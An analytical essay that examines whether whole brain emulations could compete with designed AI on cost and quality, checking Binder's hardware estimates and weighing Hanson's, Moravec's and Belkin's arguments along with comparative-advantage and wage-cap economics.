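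Slow emulations probably wouldn't double the economy every month, though. If each doubling took a year, an era of ten doublings would last ten calendar years and feel like fifty to the emulations. Ten doublings multiply output about a thousandfold however long they take, so people who bought assets at the start could become very rich even if the era felt short to the emulations.

If AI comes first, most of that early growth could happen without emulations. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Binder argues from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. If emulations arrived a year or more after such an economy got going, its output would already have doubled without them.

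## What would it cost to run an emulation instead of an AI?

An emulation that arrived after human-level AI would compete with it for chips as well as customers. A data centre could run either, so an employer would compare what each costs for the same work. The contract lawyer's running cost of $5 an hour was invented. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, Binder tries to work out a realistic figure and gets about $40,000 an hour. The calculation is in the memo's appendix, which Claude mostly wrote, so the steps need checking.

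### Counting the arithmetic

Binder starts from a model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe as moderately complex. It divides each neuron into five electrically connected compartments and tracks the ion channels in each. Its synapses grow weaker or stronger for a short time after use. The computer updates the whole model 10,000 times for each second of brain activity.

A neuron in this model takes about 3.45 million arithmetic operations per second. A synapse takes 80,000, or eight per update. For a whole brain running at human speed, that gives:

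- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million = 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second
- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 = 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second

The total is still about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, because synapses account for 98% of it. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind per second, so running the model would take about 209,000 chips.

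The H100 is about fifteen times faster at multiplying large, dense grids of numbers than at other arithmetic, because it has special circuits for that. Language models consist mostly of such multiplications, but a brain emulation couldn't use those circuits because the brain's wiring is too sparse and irregular. Zanichelli and colleagues thought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by Elon Musk's xAI, could run a human emulation, but they used the faster rate. At the slower rate of 67 trillion operations per second per chip, Colossus would provide about half the computing power this model requires.

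Even 209,000 chips would be too few for a program that updates every synapse at every step. Each update fetches 16 bytes from memory, for a total of 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) per second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second, so fetching alone would take nine million chips. A carefully written program can fetch less by reusing some of the data while it is still on the chip, and Binder estimates that this kind of program would need 400,000 to a million H100s.

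### Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives

Most of that computation is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, and no signal arrives in over 99.9% of the updates. Between signals, a synapse's variables decay along a known curve, so the program can skip the synapse until the next signal arrives and then calculate its current state directly, which takes about 100 operations. If a signal arrives once a second, the synapse needs 100 operations per second instead of 80,000, an 800-fold reduction. With three signals a second, the reduction is about 270-fold.

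The whole brain benefits much less, because the voltages inside neurons change continuously and still need updating at every step. The neurons' 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations go from 2% of the total to nearly all of it, and the total falls only about 44-fold. Some of that gain is lost because a neuron's roughly 2,000 synapses are scattered through memory, often on other chips, and GPUs handle scattered data badly. Nobody has measured this delay on tens of thousands of chips. Binder allows for a 10- to 50-fold speed-up, with 25-fold as the central figure.

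The original model can't form lasting memories, so Binder doubles both the arithmetic and the memory to add long-term learning. Storing most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 then doubles the speed of each chip. With a 25-fold saving, the arithmetic should need about 9,000 H100s. The appendix gives about 5,000, apparently because it counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice. The mistake changes how fast the emulation can run. It doesn't change the final number of chips, because holding the synapses in memory takes more than 9,000.

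### Fitting the synapses into memory

A program can skip updating an idle synapse, but it still has to store that synapse's data. The memo's main text puts the data for all the synapses at 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so this would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips. Yet Binder estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips.

The appendix makes two reductions to close the gap. Using 16-bit numbers reduces 5 petabytes to about 3.5. Pruning, which deletes the weakest synapses, reduces it to 2 petabytes in the central case and 1 in the optimistic case. Rounding down accounts for the remaining difference.

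| What the program stores | Memory | H100s needed | Binder's rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, in 32-bit numbers | 5 petabytes | 62,500 | – |
| Everything, mostly in 16-bit numbers | 3.5 petabytes | 43,750 | 40,000 |
| The same, with moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| The same, with aggressive pruning | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 |

The central estimate therefore depends on pruning. Binder thinks pruning is plausible because synapses vary greatly in strength, but concedes that nobody has validated it in a detailed brain simulation. The main text presents pruning as a possible way to get below 10,000 to 40,000 chips, although most of that range already assumes it. Without pruning, an emulation needs about 44,000 chips, or about 56,000 if the data used for learning has to stay in 32-bit numbers. Pruning might also reduce fidelity, since some of what the lawyer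 knows could be stored in her weaker synapses.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) avoided the memory problem in a way that an emulation could not. It simulated 86 billion very simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It used brain scans to estimate how densely each small region connected to the others, and a random number generator to choose the individual synapses. The program didn't have to store these synapses because it could regenerate them from the same starting number whenever a neuron fired. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. But the method only works if the synapses are random and never change. The lawyer's synapses come from her life and have to change as she learns, so the computer must store them.

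### Why it can't run much faster

The simulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds, so the computer has 100 microseconds to finish each step at human speed and 20 at five times human speed. In that time, every chip has to update its own neurons and exchange signals with other chips.

With 20,000 chips, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for synapses and communication. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons. Renting more chips would give each one fewer neurons to update, but at a hundred times human speed a step lasts only one microsecond, roughly the time one message takes to travel between chips. A single network hop on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds.

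Feng and colleagues ran into this limit. Their messages averaged 357 bytes, and a network link that works best with 8-kilobyte packets would use only about 4% of its capacity if it sent them separately, so they bundled messages together. Signals also take time to travel through a real brain, about 76 steps on average in their model, which let them send most messages before they were due. These methods worked well up to a point, but doubling the number of nodes simulating half a brain from 9,216 to 18,432 made the simulation only about 1.5 times faster, because the processors no longer had enough calculation to do while messages travelled. In the full simulation, the machine achieved about 1% of its theoretical peak arithmetic speed.

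Binder concludes that an emulation on 20,000 chips could run at up to about five times human speed, which looks too high. If the arithmetic for human speed takes 9,000 chips, 20,000 chips can reach only a little over twice human speed, and five times would take about 45,000. The operator could rent that many, but an hour of the emulation's work, measured in its own time, would cost about the same as at the lower speed.

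Existing simulations are much slower than these estimates assume. The simplified Fudan simulation of 2024 ran at 1/120 of real time. If its 14,000 GPUs rented for $2 an hour each, simulating an hour of brain activity would cost about $3.4 million. Binder's estimate is therefore a forecast of what good software, which nobody has written yet, could do with current chips.

### What an hour of work would cost

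Binder uses a rental price of $2 per H100 per hour, so 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. An hour of the emulation's own working time would then cost $40,000 at human speed, $8,000 at five times human speed, or about $18,000 at the more realistic double speed. Binder puts a skilled knowledge worker at about $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much.

With current hardware, then, an emulation would fail the wage test even if designed AI did not exist, because a client could hire the biological lawyer for less. Hardware would have to become at least 40 times cheaper before the copying of workers in Hanson's scenario could begin, and his billions of copies would need far more of it than exists. According to one forecast that Binder uses, the world's stock of AI computing will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. That could run about 2,000 emulations if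 it were used for nothing else.

Running a designed AI is far cheaper than running an emulation. Binder assumes that one copy of a frontier model runs on 8 to 16 H100s, which together cost $16 to $32 an hour. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 such copies. If the models of 2028 to 2030 need 100 chips each, the same chips could still run 200 copies.

Comparing the cost of a finished product makes the gap look even larger. A 2,000-word memo takes a language model about 3,000 tokens (word fragments). At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the memo costs between 3 and 9 cents. An emulation working at human speed for three hours would cost $120,000, over a million times more. This comparison is unfair to the emulation because it counts only the AI's final text. A model that first read documents and wrote several drafts might process a hundred times as many tokens. Its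 memo would then cost $3 to $9, and the emulation would still cost more than 10,000 times as much.

### How far the estimate could be wrong

Simpler neurons could let an emulation run faster, but they wouldn't reduce the memory needed for its synapses. The simplest common model, which adds up incoming signals and fires at a threshold, needs only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Binder's model needs roughly 90 to 860 times as much arithmetic per neuron. But with either model, recording where each of 170 trillion synapses leads, at 4 bytes each, takes 680 terabytes. That would fill 8,500 H100s, at $17,000 an hour, without storing how strong the synapses are. Only pruning synapses or recording the wiring more compactly would reduce this.

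This may be why Schons's estimate for the simplest neurons is also about 20,000 GPUs. Binder reaches that figure by starting with a much more demanding model and then applying savings that nobody has achieved at this scale, so the agreement supports the figure less than it seems to.

The number of synapses matters more, and estimates differ tenfold. Feng and colleagues use 100 trillion. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) uses a quadrillion, which would take a petabyte even at one byte per synapse. At about 20 bytes per synapse, roughly what Binder allows before pruning, the lower count would fill the memory of 25,000 H100s and the higher count 250,000.

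Modeling neurons in more detail could also raise the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a faithful emulation might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments instead of 5, simulating the neurons alone would take about 230,000 H100s, and updating them only when signals arrive wouldn't help because their voltages change all the time. The model also leaves out the brain's non-neuronal cells and chemical signals that spread beyond the synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain, across all levels of detail, ranged from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second.

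*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) multiplies the number of neurons by the operations per firing and by the fastest rate at which neurons can fire. This gives between 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 1.72 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. A second method, based on how much information the brain stores, gives 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The arithmetic alone would take between 1,300 and 93,000 H100s. Binder's estimate falls within this range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any other reasonable guess.

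Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a much lower central estimate in 2020 of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for the brain's work. On that estimate, the lawyer's copy would cost less than the lawyer. Fifteen H100s could run it for $30 an hour, and a program that could use their faster circuits might need only one, at $2 an hour.

But Carlsmith was investigating how much computing would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, according to notes from his research published in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson*. A program could match that performance without copying anyone's neurons. If he is right, a program can do the brain's work with about a thousand times less arithmetic than Binder's copy of a brain needs, and engineers designing an AI can look for such a program directly. An emulation could benefit only if somebody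 compressed it into a smaller network that still behaved like the person.

Brain-like chips are a better prospect for emulations, because they are built to do work only when a signal arrives. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, which describes running the fruit fly's wiring on Intel hardware, points out that most such chips, unlike GPUs, don't slow down when the wiring is complex. But the existing machines are small. Hala Point, a large system of this kind at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain would need about 75 of these systems for its neurons and about 1,300 for its synapses. Brain-like chips also suit simple neurons better than detailed ones, whose voltages never stop changing. An hourly price for 1,300 research machines is hard to estimate, so nobody can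 yet tell whether they would be cheaper than GPUs.

### Why cheaper chips would not be enough

Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, so the cost of an emulation may fall below $40,000 an hour. If the price of the necessary hardware halved every two years, an emulation running at human speed would cost $200 an hour after about fifteen years. It could then compete with a skilled biological worker, but AI would have become cheaper too.

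Let *p* be the hourly price of a chip. Suppose an emulation needs *E* chips and runs at *s* times human speed, so an hour of its work costs *pE*/*s*. Suppose a copy of an AI needs *A* chips and does as much in an hour as a person does in *q* hours, so the same work costs *pA*/*q*. Dividing the first cost by the second gives

(*pE*/*s*) ÷ (*pA*/*q*) = *Eq*/(*As*)

The price of a chip cancels out of the comparison. If the emulation needs 20,000 chips, the AI needs 8, and both work at human speed, the emulation costs 2,500 times as much, whether chips rent for $2 an hour or 2 cents. With the figures most favourable to the emulation (10,000 chips, five times human speed, and an AI that needs 100 chips to do one person's work), it still costs 20 times as much. After the fifteen years of falling prices, the emulation would cost $200 an hour and an AI on 8 chips would cost 8 cents. An employer would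 pay the higher price only if the AI could not do the job, in which case *q* is zero and the comparison no longer applies.

To close the gap, emulations would need improvements that help them more than they help AI. Better simulation software or brain-like chips could do this. Emulations are limited by memory and communication, but ordinary chips have improved faster at arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. They also report that a leading supercomputer of 2024 does arithmetic about 42,400 times faster than one of 2004 but has only about 540 times as much memory. Emulations therefore gain less from each new generation of chips than the growth in arithmetic speed suggests. Large language models also need a lot of memory, so the gap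 between emulations and AI has probably widened by less than these figures imply.

Cheaper hardware would still make a great difference to an emulation that lives entirely on investments. Running continuously at $40,000 an hour costs about $350 million a year, which would require nearly $9 billion invested at a 4% return after inflation. At $200 an hour, about $44 million would be enough.

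## On the same hardware, would designed AI do every job better?

Emulations could overcome a large cost disadvantage if designed AI had lasting weaknesses. Hanson expects many such weaknesses, but other writers, starting in the early 1990s, have expected very few.

### A mind that needs a body

In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagines programs and copied human minds sharing an enormous computer network, where they trade work for memory and processing time. Those that earn too little to cover their needs shrink and disappear.

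Copied humans would be at a disadvantage because human minds do badly without bodies. Moravec says people in a sensory deprivation tank start to hallucinate after about twelve hours. An emulation would therefore need a simulated body and surroundings. He estimated that a brain would fit into 10<sup>15</sup> bits of storage, and that the body and surroundings would take a thousand times as much. An equally intelligent AI could do without the simulated body and surroundings.

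Moravec's example of a mind with no body is a chess program. It has no data about wooden pieces or a staring opponent. It works with a compact mathematical description of the position, and draws a board on the screen only because human players want one. Moravec compares a copied human in this setting to someone in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. The copy would need the board, and all other data would also have to reach it as something it could see or handle, such as accounting entries in the form of coins, or other programs in the form of animals. The emulated brain would then have to turn the picture of a coin back into a number. Its employer would pay for both steps, although the computer already had the number.

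His storage estimate now looks much too high. A video game can draw a convincing office on one graphics chip, while the brain would need thousands. The translation is a more serious drawback. At 250 words a minute, the lawyer's copy would need almost seven hours of subjective time to read a 100,000-word contract, and by the end she would have forgotten some of the beginning. A language model can read the whole text within minutes.

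This handicap grows with the number of things a worker has to look at. It would make an emulated bookkeeper uncompetitive, but would hardly affect an emulated executive who read ten pages and thought about them for a week. When the customer is a biological human, designed AI also has to draw the board.

Moravec conceded that a few copied humans might make a living from human-flavoured art. He expected most of the others to replace parts of themselves with AI programs until they were no longer human.

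### What a faithful copy inherits

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, Binder extends the objection from the body to the brain. Evolution worked under severe physical limits and could use only the learning methods that chemistry and myelin (the fatty insulation around nerve fibres) allow. Much of the brain's computing is irrelevant to abstract thought. Binder also thinks the brain has more adjustable connections (synapses) than it needs to learn from its experience. With 170 trillion synapses, a thirty-year-old has about 180,000 for every second of life. A faithful copy would inherit all these inefficiencies, as would a compressed copy that still thought like the person.

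The point about spare connections is the least convincing, because people's many synapses may be part of the reason they learn from far less text than language models do.

It is also hard to say which mental functions are irrelevant to a job. In the comments on Hanson's 2017 blog post *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, one reader suggested stripping emulations down for each job. A help-line worker could lose the capacity to take offence, and a programmer could lose sexual urges and the desire for glory. Another reader objected that workers need their social abilities to deal with colleagues and customers. People may also reason about abstract problems by picturing them in space, and whatever lets someone love a spouse may also make them loyal to a firm. If so, removing these abilities would make an emulation worse at its job. But this doesn't show that designed AI needs them, since language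 models can draft contracts without having loved anyone.

Binder concludes that for almost any cognitive task, engineers can probably train a specialised AI that does it better and more cheaply than any human, emulated or not. The brain's biological limits show that better designs are possible, but engineers might still fail to find them for some kinds of work. Binder also argues that if emulations arrive after human-level AI, they can compete on quality only if AI progress stalls at about the level where it makes emulation possible. Such a stall would be unlikely after several years of rapid progress.

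In *Lena, or the road not taken* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Misha Belkin argues that there is unlikely ever to be any demand for emulated labour. The title refers to *Lena*, a 2021 short story by Sam Hughes about Miguel Acevedo, the first person to have his brain scanned into a file that computers can run. Millions of copies of him are at work at any moment. Uploads in the story operate vehicles, write reports and translate, so they must be better or cheaper than other AI in that world. Belkin points out that real AI already matches or beats the fictional uploads at many of these tasks. He adds that a simulated brain still carries the "legacy code" of evolution, and that using one to write software "makes no more sense than using human brains to perform long division".

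Even if designed AI did the jobs that brain copies have in fiction better, that would be weak evidence that it would do every job better. Storytellers choose work that readers can recognise from a few words, and work that is easy to describe may also be easy to automate. Companies kept hiring accountants after calculators took over long division.

Belkin also makes a better argument, based on how AI developed. In 2000, building an intelligent machine seemed to require several conceptual breakthroughs, while brain mapping had a long but plausible path from worm to fly to mouse to human. Researchers then found they could produce intelligence by using huge amounts of data and computing power, with methods not very different from those of 2000. Training a mind doesn't require understanding it any more than copying one would, and training already works.

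### Hanson's case for coexistence

In 2017, Hanson asked why people were so sure that humanlike software would lose to other software once both ran on the same hardware. The usual answers were that other software is less biased, remembers more reliably, and is easier to enlarge and modify. But a spreadsheet already has most of those advantages. When he polled his Twitter followers, only about a quarter expected humanlike software to lose badly to the kinds of software people were already writing. Most expected an entirely new kind to win. Hanson objected that a new kind would start with less investment behind it and that other systems would not yet suit it, whereas brain software already fits human language, firms, law and government.

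In 2019, Hanson also argued from the history of technology that an old technology survives if the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. People still walk although they have cars, build with wood although they have steel, and buy paper books although they have electronic ones. But most driving is now on asphalt, although gravel still covers many roads, and in rich, hot countries air conditioning has mostly replaced fans and thick walls. He thinks that when a new technology completely replaces an old one, the cause is usually one or a few key innovations, and seldom many small ones.

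Hanson expects minds and programs to coexist for a long time because both come in many varieties and mental work covers a vast range of tasks. He notes that machines have been replacing human muscle for centuries without any general machine taking over all physical work at once, and that people still do many important tasks by hand.

He thought computers might still take every job, because biological brains run on hardware that hardly improves while computers get better at nearly everything at once. Emulations would remove this disadvantage by running brain software on the same chips as other software. He expected them to be so much cheaper than people that they would take back many jobs people had recently lost to computers.

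But access to the same chips is not much help to software that needs thousands of times as many of them. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose AI's cost advantage over emulations, counted in factors of ten, follows a bell curve across jobs, with average *m* and standard deviation *s* (a measure of the spread). Emulations are cheaper wherever the advantage falls below zero, which happens in a share of jobs equal to

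Φ(−*m*/*s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If the average equals the spread, emulations keep 16% of jobs. If the average is twice the spread they keep about 2%, and if it is three times the spread, about one job in 740.

To keep a tenth of all jobs, emulations need *m* to be no more than 1.28 times *s*. If an emulation typically costs 2,500 times as much as an AI, *m* is 3.4, so *s* has to be at least 2.65, which means AI's advantage would have to vary between jobs by a typical factor of about 450. If an emulation costs only 20 times as much, the figure most favourable to emulations in Binder's estimates, a factor of about ten is enough. Tenfold variation is easy to believe, but 450-fold is harder to believe unless there are many jobs that AI can't do at all, and those would not fit on a bell curve.

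Hanson's examples of walking, wood and paper books also had the advantage of being widespread before their rivals appeared, so people had the skills, tools and habits to keep using them. Emulations would lack this advantage, since they would probably arrive after AI had taken over much of the work. The history of technology is more encouraging for biological workers, because they already have the jobs.

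### Integrated brains and rotting code

Hanson's most original argument is about how evolution and programmers write "code", a word he uses for the structures in a brain as well as for computer programs. He set it out in January 2019 in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*

Programmers often find that their software "rots", becoming more fragile and harder to change each time they adapt it to new conditions, until starting again takes less work. Hanson attributes this to how people write code. A programmer who needs a new function usually opens a blank screen, writes a separate piece of code and connects it to the rest in as few places as possible. Such code is modular, so a change in one part forces few changes elsewhere. But because computer memory is cheap, programmers put little effort into finding one general method that could replace several similar ones.

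Brain tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy, so as brains evolved, new abilities often had to fit into existing tissue. Over a very long time, this constraint forced brains to evolve general methods that could do many jobs. On Hanson's account, the result is a tangled package that is hard to split into useful parts, but it is unusually general and well organised. The inherited systems people learn with also show little sign of decay, although people themselves become less flexible with age.

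From this, Hanson predicts which jobs each kind of software would win. A brain uses all of itself even for a simple step-by-step calculation, so ordinary software is better for small, separate tasks. It also suits tasks that change quickly, because the code would soon need rewriting anyway. Brains are better at broad, stable tasks that depend on many other tasks. In general, Hanson expects brains to manage the big picture and ordinary software to manage the details. In a law firm, for example, software might check every cross-reference in a contract while a copy of the lawyer's brain decided whether the client should sign it. He also thinks each kind of software works most easily with its own kind, so whichever kind leads in a group of connected tasks tends to keep its lead.

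He concedes that artificial code may eventually become as well integrated as a brain. But he says that if emulations come first, the descendants of brain software may also have improved by then.

### From 5% to 80%

Hanson said his forecast would fail if a single research team discovered a few key insights and quickly built a system that did almost all mental work better than anything else. He thought this possible but very unlikely, because progress in computer science had not come in bigger jumps than progress in most other fields. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that even an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings. That ability would be hard to get from one insight.

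Without such an invention, Hanson expected emulations to have plenty of work whenever they arrived. He thought *The Age of Em* would still be quite relevant if they earned only 10% of world income. In the book, he had expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 5% of future situations, or at least 30% if his main assumptions held. In 2019, without assuming anything, he put the chance that the book would prove a useful guide at 80% and offered to bet on it at even odds.

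The first figure is about what share of possible futures the book would help people understand, while the second is about whether a period like the one in the book will ever happen. Under Hanson's terms, that period has to come within some number of economic doublings after emulations become as cheap as the median human worker, and more than some share of world income has to pay for emulations' work during it. He left both numbers open. One reader proposed a clearer bet, that emulations' salaries would always stay below 10% of world output.

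Even allowing for the change of question, 80% is very high. The forecast requires that emulations get built, become as cheap as people, earn a large share of income, and live in a world that resembles the book. If these four conditions are independent, each needs a probability of about 95% for the forecast to reach 80%. Hanson said he had become more confident by thinking through the theory, and he didn't cite any new evidence about brains.

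He has been more cautious since. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated article written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he put human-level AI at around 2150 and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. He thought emulations were only "a bit more likely" than systems based on language models to reach human level first. In 2026, he said in Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* that he fears the future in his book "will be put off for longer than I had hoped". He blamed the delay on a decline in how well human cultures adapt, not on competition from AI.

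In the same interview, he still gave emulations a "substantial chance" of being the first human-level AI, and gave the book's scenario "at least a 1% chance". He used the 1% figure to explain why the book was worth writing, not to replace the 80% estimate. His reasoning was that if there were a hundred books about the future, one of them could cover a scenario with a 1% chance. Still, this is a much more modest defence than an offer to bet at even odds.

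He still argues that large programs inevitably decay, most recently in the 2025 podcast *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*. In an episode of another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, he compares human brains to legacy software, the same comparison Belkin uses against emulations.

### How the premises look now

The Twitter followers who expected a new kind of software seem to have been right. In 2019, Hanson mentioned only in passing that statistical analysis of large datasets had produced a few parts of artificial code. Systems built roughly that way now do much of the work he was discussing. They also avoided the slow start he predicted for newcomers, because investors have spent enormous sums on them and because they were trained on existing contracts, laws and office email, so they fitted human institutions from the beginning.

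Hanson was right that no single team would discover general AI and leave everyone else behind. Several companies spent years training larger and larger versions of the same kind of network, and each could see roughly what the others had achieved. But he thought general AI would need one great insight, and assumed that without such a sudden discovery, AI would remain a collection of specialised tools for a long time. Instead, the companies' gradual work produced general AI, and one model can now draft a contract, translate it and write the software that files it.

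The argument about integration has also weakened. A language model is closer to Hanson's description of a brain than to his description of a program. It is densely connected and hard to split into useful parts, and it keeps working when engineers delete some of its connections. It also faced a pressure like the one he says shaped the brain, because it is trained on far more text than it could store word for word and so has to find general patterns.

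A reader of Hanson's blog made part of this argument years ago. The reader said that hand-written programs usually break when they are half changed, but training alters a network in small steps that each leave it working, so it can use what it already knows to learn a new task. Hanson replied that networks had not yet dealt with systems as complex as the ones that rot, and he doubted that they would do better. Networks now handle far more complex work, but it is still unclear whether one could keep learning for decades without decay, because companies replace their models so often. The simpler explanation for this is that the new models are better, though Hanson could see each replacement as a rewrite from scratch.

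Hanson and Binder could both be right about the brain, though one describes a compact design and the other a wasteful one. The inherited design may be compact, while the wiring that develops over a person's life is wasteful. An emulation has to run all of that wiring. Engineers could try to borrow only the inherited design's learning rules, many of which neuroscientists would have to work out anyway before they could run an emulation.

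Hanson proposed testing his theory on code written by other code. He expected such code to be even more modular, worse organised and quicker to rot than code written by people. Programmers already regenerate the output of simple code generators instead of editing it. AI agents now write a great deal of software, so researchers could compare how long it stays easy to change with how long human-written software does.

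But even if AI-written code does rot faster, that may not matter much. Rot was a serious weakness when human programmers had to rewrite the code, but AI could do it for far less money. Suppose a company pays people $1 million to rewrite a program every ten years, or $100,000 a year. If an AI can rewrite it for $10,000, the company saves 90% even if the new version lasts only one year.

Hanson argues that each kind of software works best with its own kind, which now favours AI. If AI is already handling a firm's correspondence, accounts and research when emulations arrive, an emulated lawyer will have trouble working with those systems.

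His claim that mental work is varied has held up better. AI's abilities are still uneven, and evolution may help explain why. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an argument that evolution spent a very long time improving basic movement and agency (the ability to act on goals in the world), so these may be harder for AI than specialised intellectual work. This is a version of Moravec's paradox. Matthew Barnett, one of the speakers, thinks AI could master agency within years, and the progress of AI agents in programming since then supports his view. Physical skill may take longer. If it does, an emulated plumber controlling a robot with good enough hands would have better job prospects than an emulated lawyer.

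AI's uneven abilities can also create work managing it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy of fourteen people, some specialists and some coordinators, with a large "deep" market and a niche one. When AI matches an average person at both tasks and coordination, everyone stays employed, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 in the model's units and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. If AI instead becomes superhuman at tasks but no better at coordination, specialists form teams in the niche market, while coordinators work with AI in the deep market. Coordination becomes more valuable relative to expertise, because a good coordinator gets more out of AI as it becomes more capable.

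This resembles Hanson's division between the big picture and the details. But the result depends on the model's assumption that AI stays mediocre at coordination. The result is also about people, who are scarce in a way that emulated coordinators would not be.

### What would settle the question?

Hanson measures AI's progress by its share of the money paid for work. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he points out that human workers earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI. He would start to worry about AI displacing people once its share was high. But this measure could miss that displacement, because if competition keeps the price of AI's work close to its cost, AI could write every contract in the world and still earn very little.

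The quality of the work is a better guide, and researchers can measure it without an emulation, because a copy of a manager would have the same judgement as the original. If AI replaces the best biological managers because it makes better decisions, it would outcompete their copies too. If it replaces them only because it is cheaper, an emulation on much cheaper hardware might still compete.

The most informative jobs to test would be the ones Hanson thinks suit brains best, such as running a company for five years, where each decision affects many others and results are slow to appear. If AI consistently did that better than the best people, his argument from integrated brains would lose its strongest example before anyone had emulated a human. If people still did it better after several more generations of AI, despite heavy spending on training AI for the job, he would be right that brains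 have a lasting advantage somewhere. Even then, emulations would have to become cheaper than the people they were copied from.

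## Does comparative advantage guarantee an emulation a living?

Comparative advantage is economists' standard reply to the fear that better machines will leave everyone else without work. The principle holds that a producer who is worse at everything can still gain by trading whatever it is least bad at. In remarks quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, a discussion guide to a book by Nick Bostrom, the economist Tyler Cowen expects machines to change people's jobs without ending them because "there's still a law of comparative advantage". The same argument might seem to apply to copies of human brains.

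Suppose an AI can write 20 contracts or 40 letters in an hour, and the emulated lawyer can write one contract or ten letters. The AI is better at both, but its owner gives up half a contract for each letter it writes, while the lawyer gives up only a tenth of one. Both gain if they trade at 0.3 contracts per letter. In an hour, the lawyer can write ten letters and swap them for three contracts, instead of the one she could have drafted herself. The AI's owner gives up three contracts for the ten letters, instead of the five the AI could have drafted in the time it would take to write them.

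The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes two workers who already exist and have an hour to fill. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What about the horses* objects that economists assume a fixed number of workers to keep the analysis simple, and that this misleads them about AI, because its owners can keep adding more. The assumption also fails for the emulation, because someone has to decide whether to run her. If she needs 20,000 chips and the AI needs 16, the chips she uses to write ten letters could run 1,250 AIs, which would write 50,000 letters in the same time.

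Even for a biological human, who doesn't need chips, the principle guarantees a gain from trade but not a large one. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, warns that people's terms of trade, or how much they get for what they sell, could become much worse. Suppose next year's AI writes 400 letters an hour but still only 20 contracts. It can then write a letter in a twentieth of the time it needs for a contract, so the biological lawyer does better to write contracts and buy letters. She can trade the contract she writes in an hour for up to 20 letters, when she could write only ten herself. But her hour of work is now worth one contract, down from as many as five a year earlier.

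### Restrepo's cap on wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, works out how much people could earn once machines can do everything. Take one unit of work of type ω to be what a person does in an hour. A machine needs α(ω) units of compute to do the same. If people put in *L*(ω) hours and firms use *Q*(ω) units of compute, the total amount of this work is

*X*(ω) = *L*(ω) + *Q*(ω)/α(ω)

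Restrepo assumes that α(ω) eventually becomes finite for every type of work, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the world's supply of compute keeps growing without limit. Machines could then do any job, but for some jobs α(ω) might be so high that people remain cheaper.

Let *A* now stand for what a unit of compute earns in its best use. An employer can get an hour's worth of work from a machine for *A* × α(ω), so nobody will pay a person more than that. This cap on wages stays above zero because compute always has other uses. A person who does the job frees chips for those uses and can charge for doing so.

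In the first version of the lawyer example, an AI running on 16 H100s at $2 each costs $32 an hour. It writes ten letters in fifteen minutes, for $8, and one contract in three minutes, for $1.60. The biological lawyer needs an hour for either job, so she can earn up to $8 an hour from letters but only $1.60 from contracts. Restrepo's general rule is that people do best in whatever work saves the most compute. Her comparative advantage is therefore in letters, but she can't charge more for them than the AI would cost.

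Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* suggests that radiologists, for example, could keep the cases that need judgement, because the compute needed for those cases could read thousands of other scans instead. But the article also includes Restrepo's point that if compute becomes cheap enough, pay falls with it.

Whether people's pay reaches the cap depends on whether their work is a bottleneck or supplementary. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount or value of that work also keeps growing without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods, science and national security. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and judging as examples, and thinks academic economics may be one too.

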